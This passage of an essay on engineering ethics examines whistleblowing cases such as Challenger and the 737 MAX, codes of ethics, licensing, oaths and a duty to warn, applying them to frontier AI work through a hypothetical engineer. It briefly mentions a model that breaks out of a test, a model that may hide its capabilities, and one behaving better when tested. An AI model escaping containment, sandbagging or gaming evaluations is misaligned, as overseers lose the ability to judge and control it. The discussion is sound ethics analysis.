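In *Telecon Meeting*, an account he first gave in 1987, Boisjoly says the managers reversed a sound recommendation without any data to support them, and that they knew better. He calls the half-hour discussion in Utah unethical and attributes it to "intense customer intimidation".

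The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find something similar, since she had studied corporate misconduct. She spent years reading NASA's records and learned the technology from Boisjoly and Leon Ray, whom she called "very good tutors", according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. But she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake made largely by people who followed the rules.

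Vaughan called the process behind the Challenger disaster the normalization of deviance, in which repeated small departures from a standard come to seem safe. NASA's standard was that hot gas should never touch the O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, found a reason to think the ring would still seal, and flew again. After the shuttle came back, they treated that amount of damage as normal and judged the next case against it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers kept making repairs that seemed to work.

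Much of the Commission's own evidence fits her account. In one briefing in August 1985, Thiokol told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal was a critical problem and that it was safe to keep flying. Mulloy thought he was doing what a launch constraint required by discussing the damage before each flight. Lund said he did not realise for several days that the burden of proof had switched. Boisjoly himself had accepted flying in warmer weather.

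But gradual drift doesn't explain why managers held back test results or told an engineer to hide how urgent a problem was. It also doesn't easily explain the last half hour. Mason said the discussion had brought out tests in which O-rings with large cuts still sealed. But as Boisjoly objected, the engineers were mainly worried that night about whether cold rings would move into place in time, and a test of damaged rings didn't address that. Vaughan's account is probably the best explanation of why NASA was still flying in 1986, while Boisjoly's probably better explains the decision to launch that morning.

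Even if Vaughan is entirely right, the managers aren't necessarily blameless. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission found that they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. On Thompson's account of negligence, "should have known" is enough for blame. The managers had relied on a run of successful flights, which was weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would succeed more than a third of the time.

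The same reasoning applies to a company that has released many models without a catastrophe, especially if each model is more capable than the last. Ruth could go through this process on her own. If she turns off the logs before one deadline and nothing happens, she will find it easier to turn them off before the next.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus. The position of its engines tended to push the nose up, which can make a plane stall, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) found that the plane had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. This broke a long-standing engineering principle and a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The sensor failed on a flight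 off Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both times, MCAS forced the nose down until the pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

At least three groups raised concerns about the Boeing 737 MAX, and each group's concerns stalled at a different point. During development, Boeing engineers questioned the plane's reliance on a single sensor. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that internal messages showed the company dismissing such concerns.

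In 2016 a Boeing employee asked about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. The employee was an "authorized representative", paid by Boeing but acting for the FAA, which delegates much of its work this way because it doesn't have the staff to check every part of a new plane. The representative raised the concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to deal with them. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee called Boeing's failure to address them a core contributing factor.

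Several career officials at the FAA documented cases in which the agency's managers, too, overruled their technical experts, so persuading the regulator's staff was not always enough.

Thompson wanted overseers who were both independent and well informed. The authorized representatives worked alongside the designers, which kept them well informed but made their independence doubtful. The independence of evaluators employed by a frontier developer is more doubtful still, since most of them don't even formally act for a regulator.

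The main technical finding in the committee's report isn't really in dispute, even though the report was written by Democratic staff, who might be expected to be hard on a large company and a lightly staffed regulator. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* notes that Boeing has since agreed to feed MCAS from both sensors. The committee also blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers. Some engineers spotted the flaw that others had designed, so it would be wrong to tell this as a story of wise engineers and greedy managers.

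### Foam, a submarine hull and a self-driving car

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Foam had struck shuttles before without causing a disaster, and NASA's managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but the managers running the mission refused. Once again engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe, and they didn't have the pictures that might have proved it. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote a strongly worded email of protest but never sent it. Hot gas entered the damaged wing on the way home, and all seven astronauts died.

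David Lochridge went further than Rocha. He was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which built a submersible called Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. He told the chief executive, Stockton Rush, that the submersible wasn't safe. OceanGate fired him in January 2018 and later sued him. Lochridge also complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. Titan imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and four others.

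The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the results of the official inquiry. Investigators concluded that OceanGate had dismissed safety concerns and intimidated the employees who raised them, according to DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025). Lochridge had told both the person in charge and an outside authority, and neither acted. Investigators also found that the workplace agency hadn't properly followed up the 2018 complaint. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable* reports their view that a proper follow-up might have made OceanGate comply with regulations or give up the Titanic dives.

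Rush was aboard Titan when it imploded, so he must have known that any danger to his passengers was also a danger to him. The heads of frontier AI developers would likewise die in an extinction along with everyone else. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make them better at judging the risk.

Robbie Miller, a manager who worked on testing Uber's self-driving cars, emailed executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", as SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reports. He also complained about the behaviour of the backup drivers, some of whom seemed poorly trained. He proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

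Five days later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The lone backup driver, whom prosecutors later charged, may have been watching a television show. A second person might well have seen the pedestrian in time. Miller's request was specific and would have cost little, but five days is a short time for a large company to change its procedures, and he was already leaving for another job. If he had known about the problems for months, he could fairly be criticized for writing too late. An employee who is about to leave has less to lose by speaking up, but is also less able to make sure the company acts.

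### A warning that worked, perhaps

The Citicorp Center in Manhattan is a 59-storey tower that stands on four columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, the year after it opened, Diane Hartley was writing about it for her undergraduate thesis at Princeton. Her calculations showed much higher stresses from winds that hit the building's corners than from winds that hit its faces, according to the AIA Trust's *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (2016). William LeMessurier, the tower's structural engineer, concluded that a strong enough storm could bring it down. He told Citicorp, which had crews strengthen the joints, and the tower is still standing.

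LeMessurier became a model for engineers. *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* notes that teachers of engineering ethics present him alongside Boisjoly. He had a great advantage over Boisjoly because the building depended on his own engineering judgment. He didn't have to get a warning past several layers of managers, and the bank had good reason to believe him because he was reporting his own mistake.

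The usual story has several weaknesses. Hartley never spoke to LeMessurier, only to a junior member of his firm, and she didn't know for years that her question might have mattered. 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity* also reports that the repairs stayed secret until 1995. When a hurricane approached during the work, nobody warned the people in the building. LeMessurier dealt with the danger but left them unable to decide for themselves whether to stay.

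The danger may have been smaller than LeMessurier thought. Dat Duthinh, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recalculated the wind loads and found in *Blown away* that winds hitting the tower's faces strained it more than winds hitting its corners. He thinks wind-tunnel tests from the 1970s should have led the designers to the same conclusion, and that the reason for the repairs needs re-examining. This doesn't prove that the original joints were strong enough. Even if they were, LeMessurier may have been right to act on what he believed at the time, because the repairs cost very little compared with the damage a skyscraper would do if it fell on Manhattan.

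| Case | Who knew | Whom they told | Who could stop the work | Why it went on | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Boisjoly, McDonald and other Thiokol engineers | Thiokol's executives and Marshall's managers | Those same people, and launch officials who never heard | Managers wanted proof that the seals would fail | Boisjoly left; Thiokol demoted McDonald, then promoted him |
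| Columbia, 2003 | Rocha and other NASA engineers | Their managers | Mission managers could have ordered photographs and looked for a rescue | Foam strikes had come to seem routine | Rocha stayed at NASA |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Some Boeing engineers and FAA specialists | Colleagues and managers | Boeing's executives and the FAA | Cost, schedule and a belief that pilots would cope | Most are not publicly known |
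| Titan, 2023 | Lochridge | Rush, then a federal agency | Rush, and possibly regulators | Rush trusted his design; the agency didn't follow up properly | OceanGate fired and sued him |
| Uber, 2018 | Miller | Executives and lawyers | The heads of the self-driving unit | They kept testing for the five days before the crash | He had already decided to leave |
| Citicorp, 1978 | LeMessurier | The bank | LeMessurier and the bank | It didn't; crews strengthened the tower | He became a model for engineers |

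In most of these cases somebody with the power to stop the work heard the warning, so better communication alone wouldn't have been enough. Challenger is a partial exception, because the top officials might have listened if the warning had reached them. Going to an outside authority, as Lochridge did, only helps if the authority investigates. Employees also need some protection while they wait, and the wider dispute about individual conscience is partly about whether reporting systems and powers to stop work can provide it.

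### Why these cases can't give a rate

People study these cases because a disaster happened, or because someone claimed to have prevented one, so the cases don't show how often engineers who predict disaster are right. Investigators read old emails and question everybody under oath after an accident, but nobody goes back after a successful launch to find the engineer who thought it would fail.

On the morning of the Challenger launch, there was ice all over the pad. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure them that it was safe to fly, because ice might hit the heat-resistant tiles. NASA's managers took this as a reservation rather than a clear objection, and went ahead. The Rogers Commission criticised their response but found that the ice didn't cause the accident. If the O-rings had held, few people would remember this warning or the one about the O-rings,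 and anyone who did might have cited both as false alarms.

Suppose managers at an aircraft company reject a thousand safety objections while designing a plane, and three of those objections concern a flaw that later kills people. Investigators will find those three and may show that the managers handled each one badly. But they can't show how often the managers were right to reject an objection, because nobody has checked the other 997. Heeded warnings are also hard to count. If a company fixes a fault and nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never learn whether the fault was dangerous, as in the dispute over the Citicorp tower.

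A frontier AI researcher therefore can't cite Boisjoly as evidence that her fears are correct. Her manager also can't dismiss her on the grounds that earlier warnings about AI haven't come true, because Ray's warning about the joints went more than eight years without coming true. To estimate how often such warnings are right, someone would have to record them at the time and investigate a sample of those that managers reject, including some where nothing went wrong.

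## Do codes of ethics and oaths change what engineers do?

Boisjoly felt he had done all he could once Thiokol's managers overruled him. The main American code for licensed engineers, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), requires more. Engineers must put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. If someone overrules their judgment and this endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". An engineer who followed this rule on the night before the Challenger launch would at least have had to consider who else to notify.

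### What the codes require

The rule doesn't specify which authority is appropriate, or what to do if that authority ignores the warning. NSPE's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who told a town supervisor about a danger. The supervisor agreed to look into it, but nothing happened. The board said that no black-and-white standard determines how far an engineer must go in cases like this.

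State licensing boards have made similar duties compulsory. Indiana's *864 Ind. Admin. Code 1.1-11-4* (State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers, 1980) requires engineers who are overruled to explain the possible consequences to their employer and to notify another proper authority. North Carolina's rule is more specific about whom to notify. The list includes regulatory agencies and other affected parties, according to training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026).

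The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. Under the new code (ACM, 2018), anyone who sees signs that a system might cause harm has to report them. If leaders don't act, whistleblowing may be necessary. ACM adds that misguided reports can also do harm, so people should assess the situation carefully first. Ruth's missing logs would probably count as a sign of risk once she knew what the safety team used them for.

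One clause that closely fits frontier AI calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must keep reassessing them as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. But the clause is about deployment, so developers could follow it fully and still train a model they couldn't contain, like the one in Ruth's story, which did its damage by breaking out of a test.

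ACM's code also gives some support to conscientious refusal by making a professional's own ethical judgment the "final guide" to whether to take on an assignment. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asks its members "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", but the clause doesn't specify to whom.

| Code | Whom it binds | What to do about a grave danger | Worst penalty |
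|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | ACM members, though ACM wrote it for everyone in computing | Report it, and consider whistleblowing if leaders don't act | Expulsion from ACM |
| IEEE | IEEE members | Disclose it promptly | Expulsion from IEEE |
| NSPE, and similar state rules | NSPE members; state rules bind licensed engineers | Tell the employer or client, and another appropriate authority | Loss of the state licence |

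An AI engineer can avoid all of these by never joining a professional society or applying for a licence. Even for members, the societies' penalties are mild. ACM can send a letter of admonishment, bar someone from its conferences or refuse to publish their papers. These penalties might worry a professor, but they would hardly trouble an engineer whose employer keeps most of her work secret.

### Why AI engineers don't need a licence

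Doctors lose their livelihood if they lose their licence, and so do some engineers. American states generally require engineers to have a licence if they offer their services directly to the public, or if they sign designs for buildings and roads that a state agency must approve. But nearly all states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has a particularly clear exemption from engineering licensing. Section 6747 of the California Business and Professions Code covers employees of manufacturing, research and other industrial corporations, including temporary staff and consultants, but not civil engineers. A company in San Francisco may therefore need a licensed engineer for civil engineering work, such as designing a footbridge, but not for training an AI model. NSPE (2014) has recommended phasing out such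 exemptions.

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. For years there was no licensing exam in their subject, and from 2006 they had to take one in another branch of engineering. NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas licensing board then developed a software exam, which began in 2013, but few people took it. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The national examiners, NCEES, counted 81 candidates in five sittings and dropped the exam after April 2019.

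Few people had any reason to sit an exam for a licence they didn't need, so the exam's failure doesn't show that licensing would fail to make software safer. Tim Miller, who ran the exams, said it is hard to attract candidates when state boards aren't regulating the profession.

The council of ACM, a professional society for computing, voted against licensing software engineers in 1999. A year later it withdrew from a joint committee with IEEE that it thought had become too focused on licensing. Its reasons, published in Communications of the ACM, were that candidates would have to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software, and, more seriously, that the public would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could build reliable systems. The council didn't think anyone knew enough to give that assurance.

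An ACM task force on safety-critical software unanimously opposed licensing software engineers. Its chairs explain in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM) that virtually everyone who writes such software would be exempt from a licensing requirement. They also saw no agreed body of knowledge to test, and pointed out that examiners typically took three years to update an exam.

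These objections are even stronger for frontier AI. Nobody can yet show that a highly capable model will behave as intended, so no exam can certify that someone knows how to build one that does. After three years, much of the exam would test obsolete methods. An exam could still test narrower skills, such as securing a model against theft or reporting test results honestly.

Besides certifying skill, a licence can make one person answerable for work that many people did. The task force's chairs note that when engineers submit a building design for approval, only the person who authorises it needs a licence. A law could similarly require a licensed person's signature before a developer trains or releases a frontier model. Everyone would then know beforehand who was answerable, much as Thompson wanted. The signatory's refusal would also carry more weight than Ruth's, because the company could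 only turn to another licensed person.

The company could still look for a licensed person willing to sign, and that person might end up taking the blame for everyone else. In Florida, the licensing board can discipline a licensed engineer in industry who fails to protect the public. But Elden points out in *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public* that if the engineer gave in because the employer threatened to fire him, the board can't act against the employer.

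In September 2023, NSPE adopted a position that would extend licensing standards to AI (NSPE, 2023). The current version applies to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety". That would plainly include people who build a system to run a water plant, but less clearly a pretraining researcher whose general-purpose model someone else later connects to the plant. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in making licences more valuable, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

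### The proposed oaths

An oath is easier to introduce than a licence because it doesn't need a legislature or an exam. In his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, Rotblat, the physicist who left Los Alamos, suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists, which he thought would be most valuable at the start of a career. He welcomed the efforts of Student Pugwash, an American group inspired by the Pugwash conferences. Its pledge asks young scientists to promise that they will consider the ethics of their work before they act and will not use their education for "any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment".

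Because of the word "intended", almost no AI engineer would break the pledge. Neither Ruth nor her manager intended to harm anyone. The pledge is better suited to Rotblat's decision about whether to build a weapon than to the concerns of people who fear that a useful product might go badly wrong.

Canadian engineers have a ceremony that deals more directly with carelessness. Since 1925, graduates have attended the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer, written by Rudyard Kipling, where they promise not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass. They receive an iron or steel ring to wear on the little finger of their working hand, where it touches the page as they write. The ceremony is separate from licensing, so an engineer who breaks the promise faces no penalty for that alone. Still, the promise is concrete enough that engineers can notice when they break it. Ruth might have asked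 herself whether a training run without its logs was bad workmanship.

In 2018 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed an oath for AI practitioners, adapted from a modern version of the Hippocratic oath. Two Microsoft executives had suggested the idea earlier. Practitioners would swear to take care in matters of life and death, to consider privacy and fairness, and not to play God or let their technology do so. That year Dent also recommended that AI researchers follow the spirit of the same medical oath, quoting its line about a doctor's "special obligations to all my fellow human beings".

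Almost any frontier researcher would probably be willing to swear Etzioni's oath and could do so without changing her work, because even someone racing to build superintelligence may believe she is doing it for her fellow human beings. The code proposed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* is more specific, but it is also voluntary.

### Testing the ACM code

Few researchers have tested whether codes like these affect software developers' decisions. The most direct attempt was *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals, most of whom were over 40. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was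 based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, on topics like collecting users' data and being honest with customers, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the answers, among either students or professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and made cars run more cleanly during them. Based on the researchers' counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who hadn't would have built the cheating software. About 40 percent of these experienced developers chose to cheat, which is worrying because an AI developer could face a similar choice over a model that behaves better when it is being tested.

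The study can't rule out a modest benefit. In the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 71 percent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59 percent of the others. With groups of about fifty people, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. The control group had also been told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a vaguer reminder rather than with no reminder.

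McNamara and colleagues did find that knowing about a real case seemed to matter. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would have built the software. The students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to build it. People who follow such news may be more scrupulous to begin with, but the result gives some reason to teach engineers about Boisjoly and the 737 MAX instead of giving them a list of principles.

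Research in other fields is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no effect. They also cite an earlier study of computer misuse by Harrington, who found that codes had little effect on information systems staff and that people's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. If that holds in AI, a code will have little effect on researchers who already think safety is somebody else's job.

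### Testing oaths

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, by Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on oaths. In it, 21,506 people in Britain and America earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income for tax. They could keep more by reporting less. Some saw no oath, and the others saw one of 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected.

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the share of income that people reported, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The best one nearly halved tax evasion. Neither the experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best.

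The oath's wording made a large difference. According to IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, the most effective oath named the exact behaviour required, which was correctly reporting the final income from the sorting task. The second most effective stated that misreporting income was forbidden. Appeals to morality or to responsibility towards others did surprisingly little, possibly because people filled in the form alone. This suggests that Etzioni's oath, which consists largely of such appeals, may have little effect.

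Smaller studies have mixed results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports only a small effect across several experiments, and in one of them the oath made people more dishonest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath cut the share of dishonest messages in a game from 56 to 41 percent. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, even on a lenient one-sided test. The oath reduced selfish lies much more than lies that benefited both players. This is a bad sign for oaths in AI, where people who cut corners can often tell themselves that everyone gains from a faster release.

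The best-known finding in this field turned out to be wrong. In 2012, five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom, and governments spent time and effort putting this into practice. When the same five researchers and two colleagues checked the finding, they found no effect in six studies with 5,794 participants (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*).

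They also found a discrepancy in the original study's data on 13,488 car insurance customers. Before the experiment began, the cars in one group had been driven about 15,000 miles further, on average, than those in the other, though random assignment should have made the groups almost identical. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper. Kristal and colleagues stress that they tested only where people sign, so their result doesn't show that oaths are useless. It does show how readily institutions adopt an easy remedy for dishonesty before anyone has checked it.

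### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the financial crisis, the Dutch government required senior executives at financial institutions to swear an oath of integrity from the start of 2013. It later extended the requirement to staff who deal with clients and to others, such as brokers, whose work affects how much risk the institution takes. People who break the oath can face disciplinary proceedings.

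Many bankers don't seem to take their oath of integrity seriously. Two thirds of the financial staff who swore it did not feel bound by it, according to research reported by DutchNews (*Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister*, 2016). *Swearing to be a Good Banker*, a survey of bank employees and clients, found little trust in the oath and opposition to it among staff.

An oath might improve the behavior of people who say they don't feel bound by it. *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (2021) reports a test of how bankers behave. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 51 trained auditors posed as customers at 201 branches of two Dutch banks. Each said they wanted to buy a car and had enough savings to pay for it without a loan. The adviser could tell them to use their savings, which was better for the customer, or sell them a loan, which was better for the bank. At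 a third of the branches, the auditor first asked about the bankers' oath. At another third, the auditor first asked about the oath's central idea without mentioning the oath.

Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the customer had referred to the oath. The effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted.

This study is better evidence than a laboratory game, because the advisers were doing their real jobs and didn't know anyone was studying them. But the law required all of them to have sworn the oath, so the study measured only the effect of reminding them of it. The reminder may also have worked as a warning, since a customer who asks about the oath sounds like someone who might complain. If so, an AI company's staff would be more likely to keep an oath when outsiders know what they have sworn and can check whether they keep it.

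### From petty cheating to a dangerous project

Someone who under-reports her income in a game knows that she is cheating, and she gives up only a few pence or pounds if she stops. An engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous model could lose far more, and she can't be sure the project is wrong. Her manager and most of her colleagues may sincerely think it is right. The games also test whether people will follow a rule set by whoever is in charge. An engineer who refuses a project is defying the person in charge, so an oath that makes people more obedient could make refusal harder.

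In an experiment, an oath also has to influence people for only a few minutes. An engineer who swears one at graduation may not face a serious test of it for ten years, and by then the normalization of deviance may have changed what she considers dangerous.

The experiments are more relevant to some of the more routine parts of AI work. Outsiders can't easily verify an evaluator's report on a model's safety tests, and Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of Zickfeld's co-authors, thinks honesty oaths at work may be most useful for this kind of information. The evaluator could sign a statement that she has listed every dangerous result and every planned test that nobody had time to run. Going by the tax game, that should do more good than a promise to protect humanity. It would also help the people who decide whether to release the model, who otherwise depend on summaries.

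### Something to cite, or good publicity?

A code of ethics can help engineers who already know what is right to say so, even if reading it doesn't make them more ethical. If Ruth tells her manager that she feels uneasy about switching off the logs, he can treat this as a personal worry, but if she says that their profession requires her to report it, he has to explain why the rule doesn't apply. The ACM code is useful here because it also covers him. Under the code, leaders act unethically if they set up processes that deliberately or negligently violate it.

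A code might also make objectors feel less alone. Nathan and Hyams suspected that scientists hide their concerns from one another, and an engineer who knows that her colleagues have accepted the same rule has some reason to expect their support. McNamara and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect either benefit, because its participants answered a questionnaire alone and had nobody to persuade.

Critics suspect that codes mainly serve the people who write them. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*, an article about ACM's previous code, that professional associations have used codes to establish their status and convince the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. Companies have a similar motive, because a code lets them look ethical without requiring much of them. Frontier developers could gain a lot if all their employees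 swore an oath that no regulator enforced.

A code of ethics can be written for publicity and still be useful to someone who quotes it at an awkward moment. A fair test of a professional society's sincerity is what it does when a member breaks the code or suffers for keeping it. Communications of the ACM reports that some people in computing argue that ACM should be more open about the violations it finds.

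Protecting engineers who follow a code is harder. In another case before NSPE's ethics board, an engineer rejected a shipment as unsafe. His supervisor, also a licensed engineer with the same duty to put the public first, overruled him. When the engineer took his concerns to senior management, the supervisor fired him for insubordination. The engineer then reported the danger to a federal agency.

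## Do AI researchers have a duty to warn the public?

When an engineer reports a danger to a federal agency, the people in danger may still know nothing about it. Telling them is a bigger step, because nobody can take back a public warning if it turns out to be wrong. Philosophers disagree about when and why someone has to take that step.

### Two theories of whistleblowing

In 1981, the philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for when engineers may, or must, go public about an unsafe product. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee quotes the test in full in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Engineers may go public if they meet the first three conditions below, but they have a duty to do so only if they meet all five.

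1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors.
3. Their immediate superiors did nothing, and they have tried every other channel in the company, including the board of directors.
4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong.
5. They have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

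De George has good reason to ask a lot before he calls whistleblowing a duty. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison. His last two conditions mean nobody has to risk this for a warning that people wouldn't believe or couldn't use.

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objected that this standard theory doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. They rarely prevent the harm, they usually suffer badly for speaking out, and some reveal wrongs that don't clearly harm anyone. But they are generally "deeply involved in the activity they reveal" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*). He therefore derived the duty from complicity. Roughly, an employee must speak out if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong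 and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows.

Davis tested his theory on Boisjoly's testimony to the Rogers Commission, which came too late to save the Challenger crew. On Davis's view, Boisjoly still had a duty to testify, because his silence would have made him part of any misleading account that Thiokol gave. Defenders of De George reply that a false record would have done harm, since NASA needed an accurate one before it flew again. They add that De George listed conditions that are enough to create a duty, and never claimed that only people who meet them have one.

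Those are fair replies about Boisjoly, but the theories still disagree about people who have left their jobs. On Davis's account, as CIO Wiki points out, only a current insider can blow the whistle. It is hard to accept that a researcher who resigned on Friday would have no duty to blow the whistle on Monday, when she would know just as much. But Davis's account better explains why an insider seems to owe the public more than an outside academic with the same information.

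### An engineer who can't prove it

Suppose Ruth comes to think that her company's next training run is dangerous, though she can't show that anything will go wrong. The new model should be able to do much of its own research, and a colleague on the safety team has told her that the team has no reliable way to tell whether the model is hiding what it can do.

De George's first condition, read literally, requires harm that will happen. It makes more sense to count a serious risk of harm, because nobody could establish in advance that an AI catastrophe will happen. Ruth should then take her concern to her manager, the head of safety and eventually the board. A training run takes weeks or months, so she has more time for this than Boisjoly had on the night before the launch. If they all dismiss her, she is morally permitted to go public.

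But she wouldn't have to, because her evidence wouldn't convince an impartial observer that a catastrophe was coming. She is in the same position as Thiokol's engineers, who had to prove that the booster would fail. She could do better by borrowing Parnas's argument about the missile shield and documenting what the company *can't* show. Perhaps it has no test for the danger, or it skipped one that its own safety policy requires. An impartial observer could check either. She would then have most trouble meeting the fifth condition, since the company might ignore the publicity or a rival might train a similar model anyway.

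On Davis's account, Ruth can have a duty to warn the public even if she doesn't expect the warning to work, but only if the company is doing something seriously wrong. Whether it is depends on arguments like Häggström's about imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If Häggström is right, and Ruth keeps the run going while saying nothing, she is complicit. If the risk is in fact negligible, she has no duty to speak, even if she sincerely believes otherwise. Even when she does have that duty, a warning might not be enough, because her software will restart the training run just as reliably after she posts it. She may also have to stop working on the software.

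### The Tarasoff ruling

The law offers a well-known model of a duty to warn. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may require breaking the patient's confidentiality to warn the person in danger.

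Like a therapist, an AI researcher can learn in confidence about a danger to outsiders, but their positions are otherwise quite different. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient, and an engineer has no comparable relationship with a model or with the people it might harm. Therapists can also judge a threat by professional standards based on many earlier patients, whereas AI researchers have no earlier catastrophes to learn from.

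Most importantly, Tarasoff could have acted on a warning by staying with relatives or asking the police for help. If Ruth tells eight billion people that a training run might kill them, hardly any of them can do anything to protect themselves. The closest equivalent to warning Tarasoff might be to warn a government that could stop the run.

### How sure should she be?

Ruth could put the harm of a false alarm at 1 and the benefit of preventing a disaster at 1,000. If *p* is the chance that she is right, the expected benefit of warning exceeds the expected harm when 1,000 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is true whenever *p* is above about 0.1 percent. Even if she thought it 99 percent likely that she was wrong, speaking would do more good than harm on average.

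In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the principle behind this sum, that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one launch in 100. Price roughly estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent is a million times higher, though it covers a decade instead of a single flight.

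Price, though, is asking when other people should listen to a warning, and the bar for going public should be somewhat higher. The first calculation left out De George's fifth condition by assuming that a correct warning always prevents the disaster. If only one correct warning in 100 prevents it, the expected value of a correct warning falls from 1,000 to 10, and Ruth needs to be about 9 percent sure before going public.

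False alarms may also do more harm than they first appear to, because people stop listening. If a false alarm now lowered the chance of averting a later disaster of the same size by one percentage point, that would add 10 to its harm. Even if correct warnings otherwise always worked, the threshold for warning would rise from 0.1 to about 1.1 percent. Nobody knows the right inputs, but for a danger as great as extinction the benefit should be far above 1,000, so the threshold would stay low under most assumptions. The low threshold is also a weakness of the argument, because it would justify alarms from people with very little evidence.

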